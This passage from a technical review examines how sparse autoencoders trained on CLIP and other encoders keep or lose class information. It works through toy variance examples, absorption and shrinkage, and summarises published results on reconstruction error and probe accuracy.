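Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedding has two independent coordinates. The first is brightness, which is 0.99 for bright images and −0.99 for dark ones, so its variance is 0.98. The second separates dogs from cats, with a mean of 0.14 for dogs and −0.14 for cats and a standard deviation of 0.02 within each class, so its variance is $0.14^2+0.02^2=0.02$. A head that classifies by the sign of the second coordinate is almost never wrong, because each class mean is seven standard deviations from the boundary.

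An SAE with a single atom reconstructs best when the atom lies along the brightness axis and the bias $b_D$ is at the dark end. A dark image then uses no atom, and a bright image uses the atom with a latent of 1.98. This explains 98% of the variance. However, the reconstructed second coordinate is 0 for every image, so the head's accuracy falls to chance level, 50%. An atom along the class axis would restore accuracy to 100%, but it would explain only 2% of the variance, and the loss would be 49 times as high.

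Swapping the variances reverses the result under the same objective. With class means at 0.99 and −0.99 and brightness values of 0.14 and −0.14, the single atom lies along the class axis. It again explains 98% of the variance, and accuracy is 100%. Neural collapse approaches this situation, so a good reconstruction of collapsed embeddings must preserve the classes.

An SAE can still capture the class when the label-relevant share of the variance is small. If the class variance stays at 0.02 but the remaining 0.98 is spread evenly over 98 independent nuisance axes, each nuisance axis has a variance of only 0.01, so the first atom now goes to the class axis. The SAE explains only about 2% of the variance, yet the head still classifies every example correctly. Whether the SAE captures the class depends on how the variance along the class axis compares with the variance along each competing direction.

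An SAE can lose the class direction even when its dictionary contains an atom that matches it exactly. In the first version, an SAE could have two atoms, one along each axis, with only one active per image. If the bias is at (−0.99, −0.14), the position of a dark cat, a bright dog has latents of 1.98 for brightness and 0.28 for dog. TopK keeps only the brightness latent, so the reconstruction is a bright cat. Dark dogs keep their dog latent and all cats are reconstructed correctly, so half of the dogs are misclassified and accuracy is 75%.

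The table lists these cases and adds a dictionary with one atom for each combination, such as "bright dog". In this dictionary, the bias is at the origin and each of the four atoms points directly at its group of images.

| Variances | Atoms | Active latents per image, at most | Variance explained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brightness 0.98, class 0.02 | brightness | 1 | 98% | 50% |
| brightness 0.98, class 0.02 | brightness, class | 1 | 98% | 75% |
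| brightness 0.98, class 0.02 | four combinations | 1 | over 99.9% | 100% |
| class 0.98, brightness 0.02 | class | 1 | 98% | 100% |
| 98 nuisance axes of 0.01, class 0.02 | class | 1 | 2% | 100% |

The four combination atoms have an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.14 with the class axis. Someone searching for an atom that matches the axis would conclude that the SAE had missed the class, even though the head classifies the reconstructions perfectly.

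Accuracy depends on the kind of error along the class axis as well as its size. Suppose the SAE shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth of its value. The squared error there is then 81% of the variance, but every sign is still right, so accuracy remains 100%, although the class probabilities move closer to equal. A random error of the same average size, with a standard deviation of 0.13, would make the two classes overlap and reduce accuracy to 86%.

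### Rare classes

A class can also have little influence on the loss because few images show it. The gain from an atom is the squared error that it removes when active, multiplied by the fraction of images on which it is active:

| Atom | Squared error removed when active | Fraction of images | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare class | 0.30 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 |
| A common, faint property | 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 0.005 |

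These numbers are invented, but 1 in 1,000 is the frequency of a single class in a balanced version of ImageNet. An atom for the faint property reduces the loss about 17 times as much as an atom for the rarer one, although the faint property makes a much smaller difference to any one image. If there is room for only one more atom, using it for the faint property gives the lower loss.

A class's rarity affects whether the SAE learns an atom for it more than whether the SAE uses that atom once learned. A unit-length atom perpendicular to the other active atoms reduces the squared error by the square of its latent. The rare atom would therefore have a latent of about 0.55 on images of its class, and the faint property a latent of 0.1, so TopK would keep the rare atom. But a training batch of 4,096 embeddings contains about four images of the class, and an atom active only on those images gets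 no gradient from the rest of the batch.

A thousand classes like this would together account for 0.3 of the squared error, so an SAE with enough atoms should learn most of them. It is most likely to miss classes that are rare in its training images and close to something common. If malamutes have no atom of their own, the SAE reconstructs a malamute image from the atoms for "dog" and "snow", which may remove most of the squared error. The head can still separate the reconstruction from non-dogs, but may not be able to separate it from a husky. Overall accuracy would barely change, because a class with 0.1% of the images can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

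### Evenly spread error and zero-shot margins

Suppose the SAE's error is spread evenly over all 512 dimensions of a CLIP embedding, rather than concentrated in the directions it ignores. Each direction then accounts for only 1/512 of the squared error. Even an error this small can change the predicted class, because zero-shot classification often depends on very small differences in cosine similarity.

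*Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) measured the margin, defined as an image's cosine similarity to its correct class prompt minus its similarity to the most similar wrong prompt. The median margin was 0.005, while the average similarity between images and prompts was 0.20. CLIP multiplies similarities by $t = 100$, so the median margin becomes a difference of half a logit, which gives probabilities of 62% and 38% if those are the only two classes.

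In the earlier example, a squared error of 0.10 per embedding gave an FVU of about 0.20. If that error is spread evenly across all directions, its standard deviation along any one of them is $\sqrt{0.10/512}$, or 0.014. Replacing $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat x$ changes the margin between classes $a$ and $c$ by $(y_a-y_c)\cdot(\hat x-x)$. If the two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.8, $y_a-y_c$ has length 0.63, and the standard deviation of the change is 0.009, which is larger than the median margin. If the errors are also Gaussian, an image with the median margin has a 29% chance of switching to that one rival class.

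To reduce the standard deviation to half the median margin, the squared error would have to fall from 0.10 to 0.008, an FVU of about 0.016. The requirement is looser for very similar prompts because $y_a-y_c$ is shorter, but such classes may also have smaller margins.

Real SAE errors are probably not spread evenly across directions. An error perpendicular to $y_a-y_c$ would leave the margin between those two classes unchanged, but if the error lay entirely along that vector, the standard deviation would be 0.2, or 40 times the median margin. The measured margins also clustered around zero, so many of those images were close to a decision boundary, and an easier set of classes would tolerate more error. The calculation therefore does not predict how much accuracy a given SAE loses, but it does show that spreading an error over hundreds of dimensions doesn't necessarily make it negligible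 for the head.

### Splitting, absorption and shrinkage

Sparsity also affects how an SAE divides a class direction among its atoms. The simplest case is splitting, in which several specific atoms replace a general one. In the two-axis example, splitting produced the four combination atoms, with "dog" becoming "bright dog" and "dark dog". A larger dictionary might replace "dog" with an atom for each breed. Splitting does not harm the head if each specific atom contains the part that dogs share, but a sparse probe limited to one or two latents can no longer recognise dogs in general.

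In absorption, the general atom survives but stops firing where a specific atom can do its work. Let $u$ be the direction for "dog" and $v$ a perpendicular direction for "spotted", and let a Dalmatian's embedding be $u+v$. The SAE can describe it in two ways:

| Active atoms | Latents | L0 | Sum of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "spotted" | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "Dalmatian", pointing along $u+v$ | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

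Both descriptions reconstruct the embedding exactly, but the one that uses the "Dalmatian" atom has a smaller L1 penalty and leaves a TopK SAE with a free latent for something else. The SAE therefore learns a "dog" latent that fires for most dogs but not for Dalmatians. The zero-shot head gives the same scores either way, because $\hat x$ is the same, but someone who treats the "dog" latent as a dog detector would systematically miss Dalmatians.

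Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found signs of a milder form of absorption, which they call soft absorption, in SAEs trained on image embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14. In soft absorption, the general latent stays on but gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger. For the Dalmatian, the "dog" latent might fall from 1 to 0.5 while another atom supplies the missing half. They linked general latents to specific ones by how often the two fired together on 500,000 images, then compared their strengths on another 500,000. In a standard TopK SAE, general latents were often weaker than the specific ones, and the strengths of the two were poorly correlated. Because the main trends were similar for SAEs trained on DINOv2 and on the image encodings of the language model Gemma-4 E2B, they attribute the problem to how SAEs are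 trained rather than to the embeddings.

These comparisons are indirect evidence. Grandien and colleagues point out that a strong "egg" latent and a weak "chicken" latent can be appropriate for a picture of an egg, without any absorption. Their method also links two latents only if the general one is active in most images where the specific one is active, so it excludes the pairs with the most complete absorption. They did not measure how either form of absorption affects a classifier.

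Their SAEs also contained general latents that match no visual class. One covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, which CLIP places near each other, presumably because captions use the word "pool" for all three. A classifier head for swimming pools would need the more specific latents.

Shrinkage under an L1 penalty does change the reconstruction. If the atoms in use are perpendicular, every active latent loses $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the brightness latent in the two-axis example falls from 1.98 to 1.88, a loss of 5%, while the dog latent falls from 0.28 to 0.18, a loss of 36%. Any latent below 0.1 becomes zero. The penalty therefore removes a larger share of the latents along directions in which the embeddings vary little. TopK avoids shrinkage, but it sets small latents to zero when there are already $k$ larger ones, as happened with the bright dogs.

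### When one direction dominates the variance

Language models provide an extreme case of variance weighting. In some of them, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These values, called massive activations, are largely independent of the text's content. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these activations can concentrate up to 99.9% of the variance in the first principal component. They trained SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten language models, then calculated the FVU separately for that component and for the remaining components. They also trained SAEs on patch vectors from DINOv2.

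| Model | Variance in first component | Overall FVU | FVU outside first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (language) | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 (language) | 96.9% | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (language) | 96.7% | 0.008 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B (language) | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.22 |
| DINOv2-base (images) | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.34 |
| DINOv2-base with registers (images) | 4.0% | 0.43 | 0.44 |

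The SAEs for Qwen explain 99.96% of the variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the first component. The formula for splitting the FVU predicts this. If the SAE reproduces the first component almost perfectly, and that component holds a share $s_1$ of the variance, the FVU of the rest is the overall FVU divided by $1-s_1$. The prediction was accurate to within 0.2% for every language model that Delisle and Tan measured.

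The two DINOv2 rows show that overall FVU can be a poor measure of the error outside the first component. Registers are extra tokens where the model can store global information, which removes most of the huge values from the patches. With registers, the overall FVU is 33 times as high, but the error outside the first component is only moderately higher.

Dominance also uses up active latents. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents belonged to atoms with a noticeable component along the dominant direction. One aligned atom could have represented that direction $v$ exactly. But so can two slanted unit-length atoms,

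$$a_+=\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,u,\qquad a_-=\cos\theta\,v-\sin\theta\,u$$

because their components along $u$ cancel when both have the same latent. TopK has no penalty on the size of the latents, so every choice of $u$ and $\theta$ gives the same loss as long as the latents fit within the quota. Different training runs therefore produced different sets of atoms for the same direction. In GPT-2, only about 6% of the 50 atoms whose removal most harmed the model's predictions had a close match in another run.

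An L1 penalty removes this freedom because slanted atoms need larger latents. At $\theta = 60°$, the sum of the latents doubles. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs, the share of these 50 atoms with a match rose to 95%, while the error outside the first component stayed at 0.139. The way an SAE divides a direction among atoms can therefore change almost independently of how well it reconstructs the embeddings.

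Delisle and Tan also changed which variance the SAE had to explain. They removed the first component before training and added it back afterwards. This cut the error outside the component by 34% for Qwen, but by less than 5% for the other language models. Whitening, which rescales the directions to have nearly equal variance, cut the same error by 39% for Qwen but made the overall error 2.4 times as high. These results directly support the variance argument, because changing how much variance each direction contributed changed what the SAE reconstructed.

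Reconstructing the remaining variance better did not noticeably improve the latents for classification. Delisle and Tan trained sparse probes with 20 latents on four text classification tasks, with and without the first component in the SAE's input. Average accuracy differed by less than one point for every model, including Qwen. The labels may not depend on what the standard SAE had missed, or 20 latents may be too few to benefit from the better reconstruction.

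CLIP's patch vectors have a related imbalance. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied outlier tokens, which are patch vectors of unusual length that tend to appear in plain background areas and carry information about the whole image. They trained SAEs on patches from the final layer of three CLIP models, with about 30 active latents per patch:

| CLIP model | FVU, all patches | FVU, outliers | Cosine similarity, all patches | Cosine similarity, outliers |
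|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.099 | 0.021 | 0.923 | 0.998 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.176 | 0.042 | 0.873 | 0.999 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.913 | 0.999 |

The SAEs reconstruct outliers far better than other patches, using only 13 to 16 latents. Squared error favours this because a vector ten times as long has a hundred times the squared length. The table's average cosine similarity for all patches includes the outliers, so the average for ordinary patches alone must be lower.

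A classifier needed the well-reconstructed part less than the rest. Ro and colleagues identified a group of latents that fire mainly on outliers, subtracted their contribution from the patch vectors, and trained new ImageNet probes on the average of the patches. Accuracy rose slightly for all three models, for example from 74.8% to 75.5% for ViT-B/16. Subtracting the other latents instead reduced accuracy to 64.9% for ViT-B/16 and from 80.8% to 78.3% for ViT-L/14, but raised it for the 336-pixel model. Both subtractions left in the vectors whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so the probes could still use it. The experiment therefore tests which latents matter but does not test what the reconstruction loses.

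The final CLIP embedding cannot have outliers of this kind, because every embedding has length 1. A milder version of the problem can arise in an SAE trained on an equal mixture of images and captions, where the modality gap contributes about 0.17 to a total variance of at most 1. If the SAE reproduces the gap almost perfectly, the FVU for the remaining variance is at least 1.2 times the overall FVU.

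### Larger dictionaries and more active latents

An SAE with enough atoms or active latents can avoid this problem. In the two-axis example, allowing two latents per image or adding two atoms would have restored accuracy. More generally, if the atoms span the space and the SAE may use as many as it needs, it can reconstruct every embedding exactly and so preserve every classifier direction. But a code with hundreds of active latents is no easier to read than the embedding, and a dictionary that stores every embedding, as in Gao and colleagues' extreme case, does not explain them.

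The practical question is how quickly the error falls before that point. Delisle and Tan varied both settings for GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions:

| Atoms | Active latents | FVU outside first component |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 64 | 0.176 |
| 3,072 | 32 | 0.183 |
| 3,072 | 64 | 0.149 |
| 6,144 | 64 | 0.131 |
| 3,072 | 128 | 0.113 |

Starting from 3,072 atoms and 64 active latents, doubling the dictionary removed 12% of the remaining error, and doubling the active latents removed 24%. If each doubling of the active latents continued to remove 24%, reducing the error from 0.149 to a tenth of that would take more than eight doublings, and the SAE would need more active latents than it has atoms. The gain from enlarging the dictionary was also small in two larger SAEs that OpenAI had released for GPT-2, both with 32 active latents. Delisle and Tan found that going from about 32,000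 to 128,000 atoms reduced the error outside the first component from 0.182 to 0.151.

These figures come from a language model and average over all directions outside the first component, so a single class direction may improve much faster or slower. A new atom or extra latent lowers the loss most where the most squared error remains. Unless the loss weights the error by the classification head, that may just as well be another property of the background as a class direction.

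More atoms can also restore accuracy without producing a single atom for the class. The dictionary with four combinations did this for one nuisance property with two values. With ten such properties and only one active latent per image, a dictionary would need 2,048 atoms to cover every combination for dogs and cats. A head would classify the reconstructions correctly, but "dog" would be spread over 1,024 latents.

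## What sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP keep and lose

The most direct test would be to train SAEs on CLIP and several other encoders, compare the SAEs' atoms with the class weights of classifier heads for the same labels, and measure each head's accuracy on the reconstructions. Nobody seems to have published this test, so the evidence is indirect. Some experiments measure how well SAEs reconstruct CLIP's vectors. Others put the reconstructions back into a model and measure how its predictions change, or look for classes among single atoms and small groups of latents. Several use image encoders other than CLIP, or language models.

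### Reconstruction error on CLIP and other encoders

With the same number of active latents, SAEs reconstruct some encoders much better than others. Besides the CLIP SAEs described earlier, Ro and colleagues trained SAEs on patch vectors from SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and DeiT3, a family of vision transformers that learn from class labels. All of them had about 30 active latents per patch. On ImageNet's validation images, they measured:

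| Encoder | Training signal | FVU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | captions | 0.099 | 0.923 |
| SigLIP 2, base | captions and images | 0.030 | 0.948 |
| DINOv2, base | images | 0.039 | 0.911 |
| DeiT3, base | class labels | 0.215 | 0.900 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | captions | 0.176 | 0.873 |
| SigLIP 2, large | captions and images | 0.042 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2, large | images | 0.115 | 0.917 |
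| DeiT3, large | class labels | 0.170 | 0.930 |

FVU and cosine similarity rank the encoders differently. DINOv2's base model has less than half the FVU of CLIP ViT-B/16 but a lower cosine similarity, and the large DeiT3 model has the highest cosine similarity of the large models despite an FVU four times that of SigLIP 2. Outlier patches probably cause much of this disagreement. As with CLIP, the SAEs for DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 reconstruct outlier patches far better than other patches, with an FVU of 0.001 or 0.002. A low FVU may therefore mean that an encoder has many outliers that are easy to reconstruct, so we can't use these figures to determine which encoder's class information survives best.

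The final embedding is closer to the input of a classification head. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained dictionaries on 600,000 COCO embeddings for each of their four image-text models and plotted the variance explained against L0, the number of nonzero features. On every model, SAEs explained more variance at equal sparsity than semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, an older way of writing data as sums of learned parts. They also introduce measures other than this trade-off, but none involves a classifier.

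Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, did test a classifier. They trained several SAEs on CLIP image embeddings from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, including a new type that they call the Matryoshka SAE. During training, it reconstructs each embedding many times from the same latents, using only the largest one or two, then the largest four, and so on. The loss adds up the errors:

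$$\sum_{i} \alpha_i\,\|x-\hat x_i\|^2$$

where $\hat x_i$ is the reconstruction from the $2^i$ largest latents. The largest latents must therefore give a rough reconstruction by themselves, and smaller ones add detail. With uniform weights, every $\alpha_i$ is 1. Reverse weights give more importance to the sparser reconstructions. After training, the SAE can use every positive latent.

On ImageNet, the Matryoshka SAEs reached a cosine similarity above 0.99 and an FVU below 0.01 with roughly 75% to 83% of their latents at zero. Each SAE has 6,144 latents, and with reverse weights about 1,050 of them are active for an embedding of only 768 dimensions. The low error therefore does not establish that a few latents describe an image well.

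The same problem affects another of their results. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on captions alone, and it reconstructed ImageNet images with an FVU of 0.008, almost as good as the 0.007 of an SAE trained on images. The image-trained SAE had an FVU of 0.060 on captions, so the caption dictionary transfers better. But with nearly 1,000 active latents, the caption dictionary could reconstruct the images even if none of its atoms matched anything people would recognise in them.

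Zaigrajew and colleagues also kept only the largest latents at test time and gradually increased how many they kept. With very few, the Matryoshka SAE did slightly worse than a TopK SAE trained with 32 active latents. The TopK SAE stopped improving soon after the number passed 32, while the Matryoshka SAE continued to improve, so the better choice depends on how many latents a person is willing to examine.

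### Predictions from reconstructions

To test what the errors do to a classifier, Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a linear probe on CLIP's original ImageNet embeddings and then gave it the reconstructions. They counted how often it chose the same class as before. The numbers of active latents in the table follow from the share of zeros that they report:

| SAE on CLIP ViT-L/14 | Active latents, of 6,144 | FVU | Same predicted class |
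|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, trained with 64 | 307 | 0.172 | 93.0% |
| TopK, trained with 256 | 614 | 0.011 | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, reverse weights | 1,050 | 0.007 | 98.7% |
| ReLU, stronger L1 penalty | 2,160 | 0.004 | 99.4% |
| Matryoshka, uniform weights | 1,550 | 0.002 | 99.5% |
| ReLU, weaker L1 penalty | 2,750 | 0.002 | 99.5% |

The TopK SAEs apparently used more latents in this test than they were allowed in training, so their results may be better than they would be under a strict limit of 64 or 256 latents.

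This is the clearest available evidence about classes in the final CLIP embedding, and the reconstructions preserve most predictions. The last column gives agreement with the original predictions, which limits how much accuracy can change. The first SAE changes 7% of the predictions, so accuracy can fall by at most 7 points. It may fall by less, because some changes may correct a mistake or replace one wrong class with another.

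In these six SAEs, a lower FVU goes with more stable predictions, and Zaigrajew and colleagues also report that FVU and the probe results correlate well. A prediction changes when the SAE's error is larger than the image's margin, which is the lead of its top class over the next. If small margins of every size are about equally common, the number of changed predictions should be proportional to the standard deviation of the error, and so to the square root of the FVU. Halving the number of changed predictions would then require cutting the FVU to a quarter. Going from an FVU of 0.002 to 0.172 should multiply the changed predictions by about 9, but they actually rise from 0.5% to 7.0%, a factor of 14.

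The probe seems less sensitive to error than the earlier calculation suggested for zero-shot heads, where an image with the median margin had a 29% chance of switching to one rival class at a similar FVU. A trained probe may separate classes by wider margins than text prompts do, or the SAE's errors may lie mostly outside the directions that separate classes. Repeating the test with a zero-shot head and with random errors of the same size would distinguish these explanations.

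Results from earlier layers show why we can't judge a substitution by variance alone. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) replaced the output of a feed-forward block in CLIP ViT-B/32 with its reconstruction and measured the model's cross-entropy loss, which was about 3.41 without any SAE. All the SAEs in this table use a ReLU and an L1 penalty:

| Layer | Active latents per patch | Variance explained | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
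|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 89.2% | 0.09 | 90.4% |
| 0 | 85 | 91.0% | 0.08 | 91.8% |
| 1 | 250 | 81.7% | 1.11 | 91.4% |
| 1 | 593 | 90.7% | 0.48 | 96.3% |
| 1 | 1,479 | 98.4% | 0.06 | 99.5% |

Layers 0 and 1 each have an SAE that explains about 91% of the variance, but the layer 1 SAE raises the loss six times as much. Losing the same share of variance can therefore matter much more in one layer than in another.

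The last column compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from setting the block's output to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Zeroing layer 0 raises the loss to only 4.34, while zeroing layer 1 raises it to 16.3, so the denominator of the recovery score is about 14 times as large for layer 1. At 91.4% recovery in layer 1, the loss still rises by 1.11, which cuts the model's typical probability for the right answer to a third of its former value. In layer 0, the loss rises by less than 0.1 at almost the same recovery.

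Other substitutions have done little harm. *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies a vision transformer that switches off attention heads it does not need. It reports that replacing the original vector with the SAE's output lowered accuracy by 0.12% and barely changed how the model used its heads.

According to a forum discussion of *Towards Multimodal Interpretability*, CLIP had a lower contrastive loss with the SAE inserted than without it. One participant suggested that the SAE, which was trained on ImageNet, discarded variation that helps on CLIP's much broader training data but not on ImageNet. This would fit the earlier finding that keeping only 50 components of CLIP embeddings slightly improved accuracy on Waterbirds. However, the participant was unsure how the loss had been calculated, so the lower loss is only weak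 evidence that reconstruction removes noise.

### When reconstruction and classification come apart

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) describes a method that predates most SAEs for CLIP and classifies well despite poor reconstruction. It writes each CLIP embedding as a sparse sum of the embeddings of words, using a vocabulary of 15,000 entries from LAION, a large collection of images and captions. CLIP's text encoder supplies all the dictionary vectors, so SpLiCE doesn't learn an encoder or a dictionary.

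The paper compares this vocabulary with 15,000 random directions and with dictionaries learned from COCO embeddings. The words often did no better than the random directions on cosine similarity to the original embeddings. But they kept much of CLIP's performance in zero-shot classification, probing and retrieval, and clearly outperformed the other dictionaries on these tasks.

A reconstruction can be more similar to the original embedding and still be worse for zero-shot classification. In an invented example, an embedding of length 1 consists of two perpendicular parts, with 30% of its squared length in directions that distinguish the class prompts and 70% elsewhere. A reconstruction that keeps only the first part has a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the original, but the zero-shot head still ranks the classes in the same order, because the lost part adds the same amount to every class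 score. Keeping only the second part gives a cosine similarity of 0.84, but the head can no longer tell the classes apart.

SpLiCE suggests that CLIP embeddings contain non-semantic noise, which a dictionary of words cannot express. That may be true, but the earlier caution about calling CLIP's low-variance directions noise also applies here. A dictionary of words also has an advantage with a zero-shot head, because the same text encoder produces the head's rows and the dictionary's atoms. The probing results are more informative because a probe's weights don't come from text.

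Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that good reconstruction with poor classification is easier to produce, though they tested encoders other than CLIP. They used 909,873 CT and MRI slices and trained Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK on embeddings from three encoders: BiomedParse, a medical model; DINOv3, a general image model; and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. The labels describe anatomy, and the score is ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

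| Encoder | Variance explained | ROC-AUC, original embeddings | Best ROC-AUC, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 89% to 94% | 0.907 | 0.82 |
| DINOv3 | 65% to 84% | 0.912 | 0.85 |
| BiomedParse, random weights | 59% to 92% | – | 0.65 |

The ranges cover 32 SAEs per encoder. Some SAEs explained over 90% of the variance in the random encoder's embeddings, yet their latents were poor at identifying anatomy. SAEs reconstructed DINOv3 embeddings less accurately than BiomedParse embeddings, but the DINOv3 latents classified slightly better. Wesp and colleagues conclude that reconstruction quality alone is not enough to judge whether latents carry useful content.

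They are right that one cannot choose an encoder by how well an SAE reconstructs its embeddings. But the random encoder does not show that an SAE discarded class information, because that encoder's embeddings may have contained little to begin with. For the two trained encoders, we can compare the latents with the original embeddings. With the best SAEs, the latents lose 22% of the above-chance score for BiomedParse and about 15% for DINOv3. DINOv3 loses less even though its reconstructions are worse, so reconstruction quality and retained score again rank the encoders in opposite orders.

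A result from an ordinary image classifier, not CLIP, seems to support the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Shin and Kim tried to predict which images a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels had misclassified. They used the residual $x-\hat x$, the part of the embedding that a reconstruction leaves out. For each image, they measured the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. A large distance marks an unusual image, whose predicted class may be wrong.

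With 256 principal components, the reconstruction left 27.8% of the variance unexplained, and the residual predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.766. A TopK SAE with 6,144 atoms and 32 active latents left slightly less variance unexplained, 26.2%, but its residual predicted errors less well, with an AUROC of 0.726. Shin and Kim attribute the difference to how the SAE chooses atoms. The principal components are the same for every image, so every residual lies in the same 512-dimensional subspace. The SAE uses different atoms for different images, which scatters the residuals of a class and makes distances between them less meaningful.

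This experiment tests what the SAE leaves out, so it doesn't establish that the SAE's code is worse for classification. It could even suggest the opposite, since a reconstruction that misses something about the class can make the residual useful. For example, using 512 principal components instead of 256 must leave less variance in the residual, but the AUROC falls from 0.766 to 0.747. To find out what the SAE kept, we would need to run a classifier on the reconstructions.

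### Looking for classes among the atoms

The table of CLIP predictions shows only that the reconstructions preserve classes, which is possible without an atom for each class. Zaigrajew and colleagues come close to testing for such atoms when they name their latents. They compare each atom with the text embeddings of words in a vocabulary and name it after the closest word if the match passes their checks. This resembles comparing the atoms with the rows of a zero-shot head. The atom for "smile", for instance, has a similarity of 0.59 with the word, and the images and captions that activate it most show or mention smiles.

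In the Matryoshka SAE with reverse weights, only 140 of the 6,144 latents (about 2%) received a valid name, but with an SAE of this type and size, the linear probe chose the same class for 98.7% of the reconstructions as for the original embeddings. Counting every unnamed latent as lost would therefore badly underestimate what the reconstructions preserve. Many latents may represent things the vocabulary has no word for, and others may have low similarity to the vocabulary words because of the modality gap or because they represent only part of a concept.

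Named latents can still help to explain a classifier. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the recorded gender of people in CelebA photographs, then increased individual latents and decoded the result. Increasing "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, and increasing "blonde" moved it towards female. Since the classifier is linear, its weights already determine these effects, but the latents' names make them understandable. The effect on the probability levels off because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

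An atom also may not respond to both an image and its class name. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on images and captions together and found that, for all four encoders, almost all latents fired mainly for one of the two. The atoms still seem to represent content rather than just modality. Many were almost orthogonal to the directions that separate images from text, and the atoms were poor classifiers of modality.

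We can work out how an image still matches its prompt when the two use different latents. Leaving out the bias, the similarity between a reconstructed image embedding $\hat x$ and a reconstructed prompt embedding $\hat y$ is

$$\hat x\cdot\hat y = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} z_i\,z'_j\,(a_i\cdot a_j)$$

where $z$ is the image's code and $z'$ is the prompt's. Suppose that a photo activates only an image atom for dogs, and the prompt activates only a text atom for the word "dog". The two codes have no latent in common, but the similarity is positive as long as the angle between the atoms is less than 90 degrees. Papadimitriou and colleagues use the average of each term over matched pairs as a bridge score, which identifies pairs of atoms that connect images with text. A search for one shared atom per class would miss these connections.

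Their experiments also support the prediction that rare classes are at risk. They trained five SAEs with 4,096 atoms each on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random seed, and matched the atoms of each pair of SAEs as closely as possible. Matched atoms had an average similarity of only 0.16, but this rose to 0.92 when the comparison included only the 512 atoms that accounted for about 99% of the total activation. Changing the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5 also had little effect on the most active atoms.

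Papadimitriou and colleagues found that some unstable atoms represented rare but coherent things, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, while the most active atoms covered common properties such as "red" or "two women". Chance has little effect on whether an SAE has an atom for a common property, but one training run may produce an atom for yaks and the next may not. We can't tell from the experiment whether a head would fail to recognise yaks without that atom, because other atoms could supply the same direction.

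The closest thing to a direct comparison of atoms with class directions comes from language models. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) compares the strongest SAE latents for a class word with those for its members. The class word might be "country", for example, and its members the names of countries. The paper finds that they share latents, and concludes that SAEs learn directions aligned with those of the class words. This supports the idea that reconstruction can find class directions without labels. However, a shared latent can represent only part of what separates one class from another, and words are simpler inputs than photographs.

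### How many latents a class needs

If several atoms share a class direction, we need to know how many of them to read. In the medical experiment, Wesp and colleagues classified images from only the top ten latents and report recovering 87.8% of the original ROC-AUC for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3. These percentages overstate how much useful information the latents keep, because random guessing would recover 55%. Ten latents keep 73% of the original score above chance for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3.

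Ten latents are still very few for embeddings with 1,536 and 1,024 dimensions, and adding more brought diminishing gains. For BiomedParse, the 73% is close to the 78% that its best SAE achieved without this limit, so most of the loss occurs in the step from the embedding to the latents. For DINOv3, limiting the classifier to ten latents causes more loss than the SAE does. The labels concern anatomy in scans without disease, which a few latents may capture more easily than the dog breeds in ImageNet. For natural images, *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that probes on all latents could distinguish 100 classes fairly accurately, although less so for CLIP than for DINOv3.

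In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction, starting with class directions and looking for small sets of atoms that reproduced them. They used LLaVA-NeXT, which connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model. They trained the SAEs on five layers of the language model, so the results concern what happens to image information after CLIP encodes it. The dictionaries had about 32,000 atoms and were trained on 1.2 million captioned images.

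A linear probe on the average of the image tokens in these layers classifies ImageNet about as well as probes on dedicated image encoders. Rajaram and colleagues calculated steering vectors for 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes. Each vector is the mean for one class minus the mean for the other, so it is a pattern in the sense used earlier. Adding it to the image tokens can make the model describe something that isn't there. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting.

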